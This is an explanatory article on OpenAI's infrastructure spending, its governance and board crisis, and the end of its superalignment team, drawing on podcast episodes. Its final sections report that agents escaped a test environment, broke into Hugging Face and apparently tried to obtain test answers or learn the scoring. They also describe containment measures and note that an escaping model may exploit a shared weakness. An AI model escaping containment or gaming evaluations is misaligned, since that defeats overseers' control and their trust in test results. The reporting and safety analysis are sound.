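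Electricity was the other constraint. A month before E212, OpenAI and Nvidia had announced plans for 10 gigawatts of data centres, and The Information reported that Sam Altman wanted 250. Running 250 gigawatts all year would take about 2,200 terawatt-hours, around half the electricity the United States generates.

E215 (November 2025) discussed six ways to get around the power shortage and the role of cryptocurrency miners. Miners matter because they already have large sites with grid connections, which a new data centre may wait years for. In June 2024 the mining company Core Scientific agreed to lease capacity at such sites to CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, in a $3.5 billion deal, according to Coinlive.

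In the worked example, doubling the price of electricity raises the cost of producing a million tokens by about 7%. Leaving the chip idle for the first six months of its four-year life because the site has no power raises it by about 13%. A company with chips in storage can therefore afford to pay a lot for electricity that is available immediately.

E230's guests said operators were generating their own power and using prefabricated containers to build faster. They also identified CoWoS capacity as a bottleneck that money could not quickly remove. CoWoS is a manufacturing step that joins processors and memory in one package.

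The show has a commercial connection to this subject. It hosted a forum on AI infrastructure with Power HF, which makes power equipment and is moving into data centres. WBOC's *Silicon Valley 101 and Power HF Host AI Infrastructure Forum*, a press release, includes a projection that 33% of AI data centres will use self-generated power by 2030. One speaker, David Xu, called large single-cycle gas turbines the most overvalued part of the market and combined heat and power, which uses a generator's waste heat, the most undervalued. Power HF stands to gain if data centres generate more of their own electricity.

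E215 asked where the money was coming from and whether an investment bubble was forming. Those questions can't be scored as forecasts, but E230 included a relevant claim that GPUs last longer than the capital markets assume. If the chip in the worked example lasted six years instead of four, a million tokens would cost about 31% less to produce, and lenders would have longer to get their money back. The claim came in the cloud operators' segment, whose guest was Alex Yeh, chief executive of GMI Cloud, which rents out GPUs and so benefits if lenders believe the claim. A chip can also keep working after newer ones have made it uneconomic. According to Nvidia's figures in the notes for E230, its Vera Rubin system produces 35 times as many tokens per watt as Blackwell. If customers can get enough of the new systems, the rent they will pay for the old ones may fall long before the old chips wear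 out.

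## What do the interviews say about OpenAI's governance and AI safety?

OpenAI plans some of the most expensive data centres ever built, yet a nonprofit has controlled it from the start. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose* (2025), OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations and adopted a "hybrid capped profit" structure in 2019. A company beneath the nonprofit could then take investment but capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive without consulting the investors.

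### Sutskever and the November 2023 crisis

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Fortune (2023) reported that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would take over temporarily. By Monday, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had agreed to join Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, was running OpenAI. Meyer (2023) wondered in passing in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* whether Shear's role was temporary.

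More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman. They included Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss him and now said he deeply regretted it. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a mostly new board. E131 came out the next day.

In the episode's title, 硅谷101 called the crisis a contest between two Silicon Valley forces and called Sutskever the "Swordholder". The term comes from Liu Cixin's *Three-Body* novels, in which the Swordholder controls a switch that would expose both Earth and an alien enemy to destruction. The threat keeps the peace only as long as nobody has to carry it out. The comparison fits OpenAI's board because its greatest power was to dismiss the chief executive, and using that power nearly destroyed the company.

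It also made sense to tell the story through Sutskever, because his vote was needed to dismiss Altman. The board had six members, and all four besides Altman and Brockman voted for the dismissal. Without Sutskever, they would have had only three votes of six.

硅谷101 wrote that the episode would examine conflicts that had built up at OpenAI over a long time, but its listing didn't identify the two forces. An earlier press article, *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* (2023), described a split between "doomers", who fear that AI could end humanity, and "boomers", who want to develop it quickly. It also called the board's reasons unclear and mentioned rumours about Altman's side projects and the speed of OpenAI's commercial expansion.

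Few people outside the board knew much more than that when the guests spoke. Three days after the episode, Musk was still guessing at Sutskever's motive, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk warns ‘something scared’ OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever* (2023). On 26 November, Hendrix wrote in *The Saga at OpenAI* (2023) that the exact reason for the dismissal remained unclear.

Later evidence weakens the idea of two camps. In December, a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and covers AI risk, reported that virtually every party denied having fought over a specific disagreement about safety or strategy. WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated for OpenAI, similarly concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not worries about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI had a commercial reason to prefer that conclusion.

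Most of the detailed allegations concern Altman's honesty, including his honesty about safety. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that the committee had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Altman kept this from the board. Directors were also surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he did not benefit from it. A board can't judge whether a product is safe if it gets wrong information about the safety committee's decisions, so the dispute about trust is hard to separate from the dispute about safety.

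Sutskever gave his own account under oath in 2025, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. TMTPost's *Ilya’s 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details* describes a 52-page memo in which Sutskever accused Altman of a "persistent pattern of lying". Xiaobing (2026), in *The New Yorker in-depth investigation interpretation*, says it was 70 pages long and contained Slack messages, personnel files and meeting minutes. The two page counts may refer to different documents. Sutskever testified that most of his screenshots came from Murati, so the memo is partly a record of her complaints.

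TMTPost concluded that the crisis was a failure of governance and had little to do with ideology. But its article contains some of the best evidence for the two-camps view. The board seriously discussed merging with Anthropic and putting Anthropic's Dario Amodei in charge. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic partly because of concerns about safety.

### Who should choose the directors?

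E134, released on 17 December 2023, compared OpenAI with three older nonprofit projects: Wikipedia, the Linux Foundation and the Mozilla Foundation. In the episode's note, 硅谷101 said that all three had fought Microsoft, and it suggested Wikipedia's governance as a reference for electing directors more openly. The listing doesn't attribute that suggestion to either of the people tagged. The organisations choose their boards in quite different ways.

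| Organisation | Who chooses the board | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit in 2023 | The sitting directors | Investors in the company it controls |
| Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia | Volunteers and affiliated groups choose up to 8 of 16 directors; the board picks most of the others | Donations |
| Linux Foundation | Mostly its corporate members; each top-tier member appoints a director | Membership fees, sponsorship and events |
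| Mozilla Foundation, which owns the maker of the Firefox browser | The sitting directors | Payments from search engines, mainly Google |

Microsoft's managers spent years treating Linux as a threat to Windows, but in 2016 the company got a seat on the Linux Foundation's board by paying to join as a top-tier member.

Wikipedia's method of electing board members needs suitable voters, including volunteers who write the encyclopedia and own no shares in it. OpenAI has no such group. Its employees would be the nearest equivalent, and more than 90% of them sided with Altman, in a month when many hoped to sell shares at a company valuation of $86 billion. A board elected by employees might have been more stable, but it would have been less likely to slow the company down.

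OpenAI's need for capital is an even bigger difference. The Wikimedia Foundation took in about $180 million in the year to June 2023. Microsoft alone had by then committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, about 72 times as much. Donors would not have supplied that much, and investors want a return and usually some influence. After the crisis, Microsoft received a non-voting seat on OpenAI's board, which it gave up in July 2024.

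Mozilla is the closest match to OpenAI's governance structure. Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, called OpenAI's original design "Mozilla-like" but noted that OpenAI's governance had evolved as it took investment. Mozilla's nonprofit has owned a commercial company for twenty years. But it owns all of that company, so it has never had to resist outside shareholders, which is the hardest part of the job for OpenAI's board.

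### The superalignment team and the military clause

The guest on E153 (4 June 2024) was Luo Yihang, founder and chief executive of the technology news outlet 硅星人, according to 硅谷101. The show says in the episode's title that excessive marketing had come back to hurt Altman, and asks in its note how to judge the end of OpenAI's superalignment team and the company's deletion of a ban on "military and warfare" uses. These are the show's words, so they establish what Luo came to discuss, but not which criticisms he made himself.

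OpenAI had announced the team on 5 July 2023. The Center for AI Safety explained that the team's goal was to align superintelligence, which means getting it to act as people intend, and that the team would have 20% of OpenAI's compute. This is difficult because people may be unable to tell whether such a system's work is right.

The team tested a version of this problem with existing models. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023), it let a weak model play the human supervisor and trained GPT-4 on the weak model's often mistaken answers. It then measured how much of GPT-4's greater ability came through:

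share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "teacher" is the weak model's score, "student" is GPT-4's score after learning from it, and "ceiling" is GPT-4's score after learning from correct answers. If the scores are 60, 75 and 80, for example, the share is 75%. On standard language tasks, the team's best method recovered nearly 80% of the gap with a GPT-2-level teacher. It did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to real supervision.

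Five months later, Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* reported that OpenAI had ended the project less than a year after announcing it. Both of the team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. Leike wrote on X that his group had struggled to get compute and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

OpenAI's promise of compute was smaller than it sounded, because the 20% applied only to compute the company had secured by July 2023 and was to be used over four years. If the company's total compute then grew tenfold, the pledge would amount to 2% of the new total. People familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received anything close to the promised amount.

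Other critics drew strong conclusions that month. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, described the loss of a team whose job was to ensure OpenAI's products did not destroy humanity. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, connected the trouble to the previous November. In the same week, Scarlett Johansson complained that one of ChatGPT's voices sounded like hers. Altman had promoted the launch by posting the single word "her", the title of a film in which she voiced an AI, so the charge of excessive marketing had some basis.

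Altman replied that Leike was right and OpenAI had a lot more to do. He and Brockman argued that nobody had a proven way to reach AGI safely. OpenAI moved the team's work into its other research groups. A week before E153, it set up a safety and security committee. Altman was one of the committee's first members, so it was a weak check on him.

Safety researchers may have more influence when they work alongside the people who build the products. But without a separate safety team, outsiders can't easily see how much effort goes into long-term problems. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had later broken up another group, created in September 2024, and transferred its seven employees. The group's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist".

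OpenAI had removed the military clause in January 2024. A spokesperson said the new policy still prohibited using its tools to develop weapons or harm people, but that some national security work fitted the company's mission, such as a cybersecurity project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. OpenAI had a reasonable case for narrower wording, because a ban on all military use would have excluded even an army's payroll office. Still, the change was preparation for a military business. By December OpenAI had agreed to work with the arms maker Anduril on defences against drones, and in June 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million.

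### Safety questions in other episodes

E131 and E153 are the only episodes that 硅谷101 lists under Altman's name. None of the episodes from E192 in May 2025 to E218 in December has alignment, extinction or AI regulation in its title. Regulation does come up in connection with finance. For E203, the show asked whether turning shares into crypto tokens was innovation or a way around the rules.

Some episodes are less about governance and safety than their titles or notes suggest. For E184 (March 2025), 硅谷101 asked whether people should treat AI as a tool, a partner or a rival, but the episode consists of fifteen personal stories about being moved by AI. The title of E205 is about how carbon-based life should face "the silicon-based challenge", but according to its note, the episode is a conversation with Cong Le about gene editing, the CRISPR patent war and the uses of AI in that field.

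Open models came up in E179 as a business question. They also matter for safety, because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards.

None of these listings includes a question from Hongjun about alignment, extinction risk, regulation or the safety of open models. She may well have asked one, since show notes leave out much of an hour-long conversation. The titles don't show what she herself thinks about AI risk.

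### OpenAI's restructuring and its pause

In October 2025, OpenAI made it easier to raise capital by turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose as well as shareholders' profits. Investors now hold ordinary shares with no cap on their returns. OpenAI renamed its nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation, valued the nonprofit's stake at about $130 billion, and said the foundation still controlled the business. Since that stake was only about 26%, the foundation's control depends on its special right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

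Rose Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law, argued in an earlier 80,000 Hours interview that such control matters more than money. OpenAI was then considering fully separating the nonprofit from the company. She said the nonprofit was important because it sat in the middle of the corporation doing the work. After a separation, it would be an ordinary corporate foundation that gives out grants, and no sum could easily make up for the lost position.

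OpenAI dropped the plan for full separation in May 2025, so the foundation kept its legal position. It is less certain that the foundation will ever overrule the company, because almost the same people sat on both boards when the new structure began. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reported that other nonprofits had doubts about the foundation's independence and accountability. Its directors still choose their successors, without the kind of open election that 硅谷101 had suggested.

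Altman defended the structure in an interview with Fortune on 12 September 2026. According to 虎嗅's *奥特曼：我们不急于2026年上市，OpenAI没解决对齐问题* (2026), he said that no laboratory had solved alignment and that OpenAI would not go public that year. He also said the structure allowed OpenAI to pause training against its short-term financial interest.

He was speaking after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman said the incident felt like reading science fiction and led to the biggest change in safety procedures in the company's history. 虎嗅 wrote that the model was trying to get the test answers. "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." by METR, an independent evaluator (August 2026), found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring worked.

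"Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September, eight days after the interview, to 1 October, because a research model had gained limited internet access. This shows that the company can pause when its managers want to, but not whether the foundation could impose a much longer pause on managers who opposed it.

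OpenAI also says it now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, but someone must first notice the problem and give the order. The company also requires a review and a written safety case (an argument backed by evidence) before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. The containment measures limit the damage a misbehaving model can do, whereas the superalignment team was trying to prevent misbehavior, which Altman says nobody yet knows how to do.

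David Robinson, who had worked on transparency in OpenAI's safety team, resigned that autumn. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI安全部门员工辞职，呼吁采取核电级别的防护措施* summarises his article in The Atlantic. He wrote that OpenAI had grown by trial and error, which was bound to fail sometimes, and that the failures became more dangerous as models became more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations, with slow planning and several layers of protection.

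Extra barriers help most when they fail for different reasons. If three barriers each fail independently once in 100 attempts, all three fail together once in a million. But if one attempt in 1,000 exploits a weakness that all the barriers share, such as a stolen administrator's password, the system will fail about once in 1,000 attempts, and adding more barriers with the same weakness won't help. A capable model that is trying to escape may find such a weakness.
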